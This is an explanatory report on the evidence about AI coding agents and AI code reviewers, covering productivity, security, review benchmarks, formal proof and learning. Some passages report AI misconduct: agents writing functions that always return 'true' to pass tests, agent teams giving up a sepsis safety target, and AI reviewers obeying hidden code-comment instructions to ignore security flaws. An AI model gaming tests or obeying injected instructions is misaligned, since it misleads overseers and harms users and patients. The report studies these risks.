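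The results were also uncertain because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and because developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

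In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project gains very little if the dashboard wasn't important.

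METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Seven people estimated gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. So the real gain is unknown, and a developer who feels three times as fast has a poor basis for deciding how much of the saved time to spend on review.

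### Misjudging security

In an early experiment reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 students and professionals worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model, not the coding agent now sold under that name.

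Similar experiments have had mixed results on whether AI makes code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, with 58 students, the assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs by at most 10%. In the other, with 25 participants, Copilot made code more secure on a complex problem and had no significant effect on a simpler one.

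Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own test, with working professionals only. Each of 44 developers did two tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to write a program that, with the user's permission, counts the unread messages in a Gmail account. The researchers told all the developers that they would assess the code for security.

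Copilot helped people produce working code. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without AI. In the connection task, for example, nobody's code checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server. An impostor with its own valid certificate could get through, and running the program wouldn't reveal the flaw because it would still connect normally.

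Few developers realised this. After each task, they rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Only eight of the 44 disagreed after working without Copilot, and three after working with it. The difference was not statistically significant. Perry and colleagues had found more misplaced confidence among people with AI, but in this study it was widespread both with and without Copilot, which suggests that much of the problem predates AI tools.

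Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts, though doing so could have got them more help. When the researchers later added a request to review the code against security best practices, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol and 42% of the missing name checks, but it still missed several flaws in the Gmail programs. These rates are out of date because the model was GPT-4o, which is far behind those in use in December 2026. A better model might justify the developers' confidence by writing secure code, but it would not make them better at noticing when the code was insecure.

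### How faults add up

When the volume of code outgrows the time for review, more faults can reach users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team merges 100 changes a month, 10 of them are faulty, and review catches 7 of those, so 3 reach users. Then agents double the number of changes, the share of faulty ones stays the same, and the reviewers have time to read only half. If they catch faults at the same rate in the changes they read, and the rest are merged unread, 13 faulty changes reach users each month.

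| Situation | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read everything | 100 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Twice the volume, half of it unread | 200 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Twice the volume, but reviewers read the riskier half, which has 16 of the 20 faults | 200 | 20 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Twice the volume, half of it unread, with agents that make half as many faults | 200 | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

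With half the changes unread, the team ships twice as many changes but lets through thirteen faults instead of three. Ten of the thirteen are in changes that nobody read. If better agents halved the fault rate, the team would still let through more than twice as many faults as before. To get back to three while leaving half the changes unread, it would need the share of faulty changes to fall from 10% to about 2.3%.

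The reviewers could instead skim all 200 changes in the time they have. That would be better only if skimming caught more than 35% of the faults, half the rate of a proper reading. It might for simple changes, but the experiment on suggested revisions gives reason to doubt that it would for complex ones.

The calculation describes a team that adopts agents and changes nothing else, but teams can also increase the time they spend on review, and many have. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, labour spent on review rose along with the amount of code, and bug reports did not change significantly.

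### When a light check is enough

The same invented numbers show when a review isn't worth doing. If one change in ten is faulty and review catches seven faults in ten, reviewing a change has a 7% chance of preventing a fault. A 30-minute review is therefore worthwhile only if letting the average fault reach users adds more than about seven hours of work (30 minutes divided by 0.07) compared with fixing it during review.

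A misaligned heading on the library's website wastes far less than seven hours, and so does a bug in a script that someone will run once and delete. For a prototype or a chart for tomorrow's meeting, it may be enough to run the program and see whether the result makes sense. For a page that shows members' borrowing histories, seven hours is a very low estimate of the harm from a fault, so the full set of checks is easy to justify. Review also helps reviewers learn the code and authors learn the project's standards, which the calculation leaves out.

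A light check is more reasonable when a change can be undone, but only for problems that undoing it would fix. The library's developer can restore last week's version of the reservations page in a minute, but she can't unsend an email or get back a borrowing history that a stranger has copied. Somebody also has to notice the fault. The insurer's refund formula would take seconds to correct, but it could overpay customers for years before anyone noticed the error. Prototypes carry a related risk, because a team that likes one may keep using it and never check it again after a quick look on the first day.

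Too much checking also causes problems. Rahman and colleagues warn that demanding extra proof for every AI-authored change, regardless of the evidence that comes with it, can waste reviewers' time and delay good work. If a reviewer blocks a correct fix for the late fee because of a doubt she has no time to resolve, members keep paying the wrong fee.

Developers don't seem to match their caution closely to the stakes. When Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between the kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers. Some of those approvals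 were no doubt for harmless commands. But developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access, which would have limited the damage from a careless approval.

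## Handing the checking to another AI

If people can't read all the code that agents write, another AI system could read it instead. Many teams already do this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, which runs publications and events for software managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and stands to gain from both findings.

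### How an AI reviewer works

When an agent opens the pull request for the library's reservations, the AI reviewer typically starts automatically. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer first collects the changed lines, the code around them and sometimes wider information, such as a map of which files depend on which. It may also receive the pull request's title and description.

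A language model then looks for problems. In the more capable tools, it works as an agent. The model issues a command, such as to open a file or search for a name, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to determine what to do next. In the reservations example, it might search for every place where a loan's due date changes and find the old renewal page that still lets a borrower renew a book someone else has reserved.

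AI reviewers seldom run the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what reviewers using ten different models did at each step. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%. Running the code can settle questions that reading leaves open. In one case, Claude Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build a program and proved that a required file was missing from the finished version. The length of reviews also differed between models. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews ended by step 17, and half of Claude Opus 5's by step 35.

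The tool returns a list of comments, often attached to particular lines of code. Some tools rank the comments by severity and remove likely false alarms. The developer can fix the code, dismiss a comment or pass it to the coding agent. In a fully automated set-up, the agent acts on the comment without waiting for the developer. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. That protects against false alarms, but it gives nobody a reason to look for faults the reviewer missed.

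### What AI reviewers catch

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as people. They took 184 pull requests from open-source projects and 234 comments human reviewers had made on them. For each comment, they produced a test that failed on the original code and passed once the problem was fixed. Each AI tool then reviewed the pull requests, a separate coding agent revised the code using only the tool's comments, and the researchers ran the tests.

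| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Human-raised issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | | 41.5% |

These scores measure agreement with human reviewers, who get 100% by definition, so they can't show that people are better. The tests are also strict, since 82% of them inspect the text of the code instead of running it. In one project, a new field could hold at most 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, and the revised code failed the test.

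When the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments themselves, they judged 84% of them useful. The tools often found real problems, but different ones from those the human reviewers had raised. They commented more than people did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and much less on design, documentation and maintainability. The tools resolved between 7.9% and 27.0% of the maintainability issues people had raised. For example, one human reviewer had asked an author to check a setting the way the rest of the project did. An AI reviewer that doesn't know a project's conventions has little reason to object when code departs from them, just as it might accept a second copy of the library's 21-day rule.

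In an October 2026 study, Yang and colleagues measured AI reviewers against confirmed bugs instead of human comments. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects, half caught by reviewers before the merge and half found and fixed later. Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, and was not told that there was a bug. A bug counted as caught if a panel of three AI models judged that it was among the reviewer's top five comments. The panel's verdicts closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 40.

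| Model | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people found after the merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. The model caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that the projects' own reviewers had missed, which is strong evidence that an AI reviewer is worth having.

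It is harder to tell whether it could replace those reviewers. Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together caught 82.1%. The researchers chose half the bugs because they had escaped human review, so the 50% doesn't measure people's ability. The gap between 71.9% and 82.1% is more informative. It consists of bugs that people caught and Claude Opus 5 missed, about one in ten of the total.

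Reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large company codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the fall. Company code may depend more on knowledge that isn't publicly documented. Training data may also have included some of the open-source projects' later fixes, which would have inflated the models' scores on those projects.

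When reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of work were harder to review.

The study did not count false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers can find fault with correct code, and that prompts asking them to explain their decisions and propose fixes can make this worse. Yang and colleagues found that asking for a longer list of findings helped several models catch more bugs. Both results may well hold, since a reviewer that raises more concerns can catch more bugs while also raising more false alarms. False alarms matter most when an agent acts on the comments unsupervised, because a "fix" can then break working code. For this reason, *Cross-Model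 LLM Code Review* (2026) scores the final program and separately counts the bugs a reviewer fixes and those it introduces.

### How an AI review affects the human reviewer

Most teams that use AI review still have a person look at the code too. Yang and colleagues caution against trusting AI reviews too much, citing a controlled experiment with experienced developers reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, November 2024). The experiment used GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, so its AI reviews are far below today's standard.

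The researchers planted faults in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. Some worked alone, some started from GPT-4's review, and others started from a review that listed every planted fault. Those developers believed an AI had produced the full list, but the researchers had written it and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

| Starting point | Issues reported, on average | Planted faults found, median | Minutes spent, on average |
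|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 7.7 | 50% | 42 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 |
| A complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 57 |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported about four more issues per review but did not find more of the planted faults. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings an average of 1.6. For instance, GPT-4 overlooked a number converter that used base 8 where it needed base 16.

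In one study, GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the planted faults, so developers who read them first added very little. These developers concentrated on the lines the AI had commented on, whereas those working alone looked in more varied places. Tufano and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest showing the AI's review only after developers have finished their own.

The differences in time were not statistically significant, and with 24 reviews in each group the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The study found no sign that AI review saved time, but it doesn't establish that AI review took longer.

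Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of it, so an accurate AI reviewer should lead people to report more of the serious faults. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better model wouldn't shorten that work unless people stopped checking.

### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers are much better than one only if they miss different things. Suppose an agent's code contains 100 faults and any one AI reviewer misses 20 of them. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 20% of those 20, and 4 faults get through.

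Now suppose that 15 of the 100 faults come from a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares, so no copy catches them. Each reviewer independently misses 5 of the other 85, so it still misses 20 in total and looks just as good when tested alone. But a second reviewer can only help with the 85, so the number that gets past both is 15 + 85 × (5/85)², or about 15.3.

| AI reviewers | Faults that get through if misses are independent | Faults that get through if 15 are invisible to all |
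|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 15.3 |
| Three | 0.8 | 15.0 |

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman describes the extreme case, in which two reviewers have exactly the same blind spots and the second catches nothing that the first missed. A similar problem arises when the reviewer uses the same model as the agent that wrote the code. If the agent introduced a fault because the model misunderstands something, the reviewer is especially likely to accept it. The bugs that Yang and colleagues collected go back as far as 2015, so people must have written much of the code. The benchmark scores above may therefore be too optimistic for code that agents write.

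An AI reviewer from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models which found that, on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

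Yang and colleagues compared the options directly, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the starting point. In the combined set-ups, an additional agent merged the reviews into one list.

| Set-up | Bugs caught in the top five comments | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 61% | $6.31 |
| Reviews by different models, combined | 60% | $6.24 |
| One review, with a request for more findings | 63% | $1.59 |

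Mixing models did no better than repeating the same one, and changing the prompt worked better than either at a quarter of the price. The test covered only one combination of models, on code written largely by people, so a different model might still help more with an agent's own mistakes. But the result suggests that adding a second AI reviewer helps a team much less than you would expect from the independent column of the table above.

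Switching models can't help when the error is in a document that every reviewer relies on. The library's specification asked for a reminder three days before the due date, though members can renew only in the last two days. Any AI reviewer that compares the code with that specification will correctly report that they match. A human reviewer may also miss the error, but one who has borrowed books there may know when members can renew.

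Descriptions of the code can mislead in the same way. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved the code. The agent that writes the code often writes these descriptions too.

### Leaving the problem to another agent

An agent can also notice a fault and leave it for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others that wrote code. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

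No program could meet both the sepsis target and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were sent home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and teams gave up the sepsis target far more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

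Adding review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but that worked little better. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

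The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to edit any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This combination also did best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, although teams using Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. The gaps on that task were smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and the three behaviours explained them less well.

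All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks measured a choice between conflicting goals rather than the ability to catch bugs. Still, the same mechanism could plausibly occur in ordinary review. If one agent reviews the library's reservation page and another reviews the renewal page, each can correctly approve its own page, but neither will try renewing a book that someone has reserved.

### Formal proof

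Formal verification is one kind of automatic check that doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything. Somebody states a property of a program in a precise logical language, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has that property. A small program called a proof checker then accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. If whoever writes the proof has the same blind spots as whoever wrote the code, the proof will fail.

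The library's late fee makes a small example. Here is a corrected version, in whole cents:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    return max(0, min(20 * days_late, 500))
```

The property to prove is that the fee is never below 0 or above 500 cents, for any whole number of days. Three cases are enough:

- If the book is on time or early, 20 × days is zero or less, and `max` raises the result to 0.
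- If it is 1 to 24 days late, 20 × days is between 20 and 480, and the function returns that number.
- If it is 25 or more days late, 20 × days is at least 500, and `min` reduces the result to 500.

Unlike a test, which checks one number of days, this proof covers them all. It would have failed for the agent's original function, which gives a fee of −20 cents for a book returned one day early.

But a function that always returns 0, so that the library never charges anyone, also has this property. The team needs a stronger specification, such as "20 cents for each day late, up to $5, and nothing for books returned on time". The function above meets that specification too. But if the library doesn't charge for days when it is closed, the function can overcharge people even though the proof is valid.

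The same problem arises with the insurer's refund. If the specification says to divide by 365, the formula can be proved to meet it and still break the contract, so someone who knows the contract has to read the specification. A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as that the database returns what it stored. Nobody knows how to state formally that a page is easy to use.

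Proof can still save a lot of human reading when the specification is much shorter than the code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) cite a precedent from the 1950s, when the FORTRAN system began translating programs into machine code automatically. As checking every generated instruction became less practical, people turned to proofs, standard sets of tests and, much later, translators that had themselves been proved correct. Ferris and Bonilla add that the comparison is limited, because FORTRAN translated exact instructions, whereas a coding agent has to infer what somebody meant from an incomplete request.

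### The dispute over human review

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He says human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, partly because people approve plausible code without reading it closely. He cites earlier research at Microsoft which found that reviewers seldom caught deep logic errors even in their colleagues' code. He also argues that human review can't keep up with agents, and that it already takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. He thinks agents can serve the other purposes of review too, for example by writing explanations that spread knowledge through a team.

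The LeadDev figures lend some support to the point about assurance. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones.

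Monperrus offers no new data on AI review, however, and the weakness of human review doesn't show that AI review is strong. He calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. But a review by Claude Opus 5 took nearly ten minutes, though that is still much quicker than waiting a day for a colleague. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also found that two reviews by the same model had only 52.2% of their findings in common. Monperrus acknowledges that author and reviewer can share blind spots, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, perhaps using different models. The small gains from combining reviews suggest that this would help less than he hopes.

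He also acknowledges that an AI reviewer, unlike a human one, may obey an instruction that somebody has hidden in a code comment, such as an order to ignore a security flaw. No defence fully prevents this.

Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, published the same month, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) also want agents to do much of the inspecting, but they keep people at the key decision points so that somebody understands the code and answers for it. The two proposals differ mainly in what happens to an ordinary change by default. Monperrus would have a person see it only if something flags it, whereas Kamalı and colleagues would still have a person make the decision.

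StrongDM, a company that builds security software, has gone further than either. McCarthy (2026), a founder of its AI team, sets out the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People may not write or review the team's code. The team found that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents took shortcuts such as writing a function that always returned "true". It replaced the tests with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often stores these outside the codebase, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor its code to them. A language model judges what share of the scenario runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real ones.

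The approach still needs human judgment, but now for deciding what the scenarios should cover. It deals well with agents that cheat on tests. It deals less well with faults that the agent and the judge both miss, because the judge is a language model too. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so we can't tell from his account how well the approach works.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that having AI check AI-written code upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Engineers also disagree about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. When LeadDev asked, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

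Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, took nearly the opposite position to StrongDM. Its developers voted from 15 to 28 August 2026 on how contributors may use language models, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). They rejected a ban and left disclosure voluntary. They expect contributors to "understand, review, test" and where necessary modify AI output before submitting it, according to the adopted text quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*. The person who submits the code has this duty whether or not anyone else reads it later.

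Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out the weakness of relying on human review. It cites an OX Security analysis of more than 300 code repositories, which found that AI-written code was no worse line for line than human code. But there was so much of it that teams skipped the reading and discussion that used to slow them down. Debian's rule works only if contributors follow it, and they are under growing pressure not to.

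StrongDM and Debian also have different things to protect. A company can choose its own risks and spend heavily on scenarios, and McCarthy suggests at least $1,000 of AI usage per engineer per day. Debian depends on volunteers, who can't easily hold a stranger's agent to account. Based on evidence from bug detection, Yang and colleagues support skipping human review only for small changes with minor consequences, and would keep an accountable person in charge of all other changes. Monperrus proposes something similar, but thinks those other changes are a small minority.

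### Control without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have relied on reading code. She used Claude Code to build a platform that a healthcare practice now uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

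She described each feature she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's plan before the agent wrote any code. The code then had to pass the project's tests, and a separate agent reviewed it without seeing the conversation that had produced it. She then tried the feature herself on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to real patients' data. She also decided which lessons from past mistakes went into the rulebook the agent reread at the start of every session. For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question and compared their answers.

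She therefore kept control of what to build, what the agents could touch, what they carried over between sessions, and what went live, and delegated nearly everything else.

Several of the automatic checks were misleading. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data. An audit stopped running and nobody received a warning. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 10 out of 100 checks crash and 88 pass, such a report shows 98% instead of 88%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

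She responded by testing the tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. When she added a check, she had the original failure recreated to confirm that the check would catch it. The researchers later compared her accumulated checks with four published sources, including two lists of common security risks and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items.

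That coverage doesn't show that the platform is secure, and the study doesn't compare it with a system that people reviewed in the usual way. The study describes one platform and one person, who had helped create both the software and the process for checking it. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the one that wrote the code.

She could check anything visible on a page well by inspecting it herself. The clearest failures were in backups, audits and automatic repairs, where she had to rely on the software's reports.

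## What developers learn when AI does the coding or the checking

The woman who built the healthcare platform never learned to read its code. Most developers who supervise agents learned to read code by writing and debugging programs for years. Someone who starts programming now can have an AI do both. If they learn less as a result, they will be worse at judging the code that agents later write for them.

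A developer who leaves the coding or checking to AI could fail to learn two things. Skill formation means learning abilities that carry over to new tasks, such as tracking down a faulty date calculation in any program. Comprehension means understanding a particular piece of code, such as knowing that a public library's old renewal page ignores reservations. An experienced programmer who joined the library yesterday has the skills but not the comprehension, and will gain it from a few days of reading. A missing skill takes much longer to acquire, and a developer who changes jobs will still lack it.

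### Learning a new tool with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as fetching records while a timer runs. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks.

Half of the participants had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could and paid a flat $150. Nobody could use AI in the quiz, which tested debugging, code reading and concepts. It had no code-writing questions, because a web search or an AI can easily correct faulty syntax.

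According to Anthropic, which supported the research, developers averaged 50% on the quiz with AI and 67% without it. The exact gap is slightly uncertain because the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27 as 17%, when it is about 15%. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 65% for the group without AI, which fits the lower figure. Shen and Tamkin's list of corrections for their revised version of 1 February does not mention the discrepancy.

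Either way, the gap is large. The averages differ by 0.74 standard deviations (an effect size known as Cohen's d). A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. But the estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points.

The AI assistant saved little time. Developers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group completed more of the work, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster and trailed by even more on the quiz. Some pilot participants without AI had lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints for the main study.

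Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, participants who used AI scored lower on average. The group without AI may by chance have known slightly more at the start, since six of its members got full marks on a preliminary quiz about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group.

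### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers in the AI group by how they used the assistant. The table covers 24 of the 26 developers.

| What the developers did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
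| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as developers without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33%. The two halves took about 23 and 24 minutes, so learning Trio didn't have to slow anyone down much. However, the four people who left all the coding to the AI were the fastest group on average.

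The four people who handed the checking to the AI did worst on both measures. Each sent it 5 to 15 messages, asking it to fix errors or check whether the code was right, yet they scored lower than the people who had it write everything. If the pattern is real, a beginner may lose more by handing over the checking than the writing.

But confusion could produce the same pattern. Someone who doesn't understand Trio will run into more trouble, ask for more help, take longer and do badly on the quiz, regardless of how the help affects her learning. Two findings from the whole AI group fit either explanation. People who devoted a larger share of their messages to debugging tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41), while the total number of messages had no clear relationship with the score.

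The two people in the top row worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they asked follow-up questions once they had the code. They took four and a half minutes longer on average and scored 47 percentage points higher. This way of using AI looks promising, but only two people worked this way. A third who scored 40% would have lowered their average from 86% to 71%.

Nobody assigned these habits at random, so the developers who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish a causal link between habits and learning. Developers who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, which casts doubt on the idea that people learn by typing code.

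### Learning through errors

Shen and Tamkin think that the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. One task was to write a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. A newcomer to Trio might write:

```python
trio.sleep(2.1)
print("Hello World!")
```

The greeting appears at once, along with a warning that the program never "awaited" the sleep. To fix this, she has to learn that the first line only prepares the wait and needs `await` in front to carry it out. An assistant would write `await trio.sleep(2.1)` on the first try, and she might never wonder why `await` is there. The quiz included questions about what `await` does and how to debug code that lacks it.

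The typical developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who completed both tasks without any errors, 10 had AI. The group without AI also ran into many more errors specific to Trio, as opposed to mistyped names. The quiz results fit the explanation that this group learned more because it had more practice fixing Trio code. The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, which both groups had done.

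Errors can't be the whole explanation, though. The four people who had the AI debug for them ran into errors too, and they learned the least, so people presumably learn from an error only if they work out its cause. The two people who scored highest had the AI write their code but questioned what it wrote. Shen and Tamkin also did not plan in advance to compare types of question, and did not control how many errors people ran into. A direct test would give everyone the assistant but forbid half of them to use it on errors.

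### Understanding one's own code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) tested comprehension instead. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

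The study had no group without AI, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The results therefore compare people who used an agent with people who had limited AI help.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program and could see only the excerpts included in the questions.

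| Question about the student's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent excerpts is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The averages are about 67% and 84%, so the overall gap is about as large as the one in the Trio experiment. But the rows aren't equally important. The largest gap is in recognising which of two excerpts came from the student's own program, a question on which guessing would score 50%. Both excerpts do the same thing, so a student can answer wrongly and still understand perfectly what her program does.

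The gap on questions about purpose is more serious, because a reviewer who can't say what a function is for can't judge whether the program needs it. But the two groups did equally well on the last kind of question, which is the closest to predicting the effect of a change, as a reviewer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, although both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

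Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Statistical modelling suggests that two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. A better first version was associated with a gain of about 18 points, and weaker comprehension with a loss of about 20. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. The estimated loss assumes that comprehension causes success at extending code. But some students may have been more interested in the game, which would improve both their comprehension and their extensions. The true loss would then be smaller.

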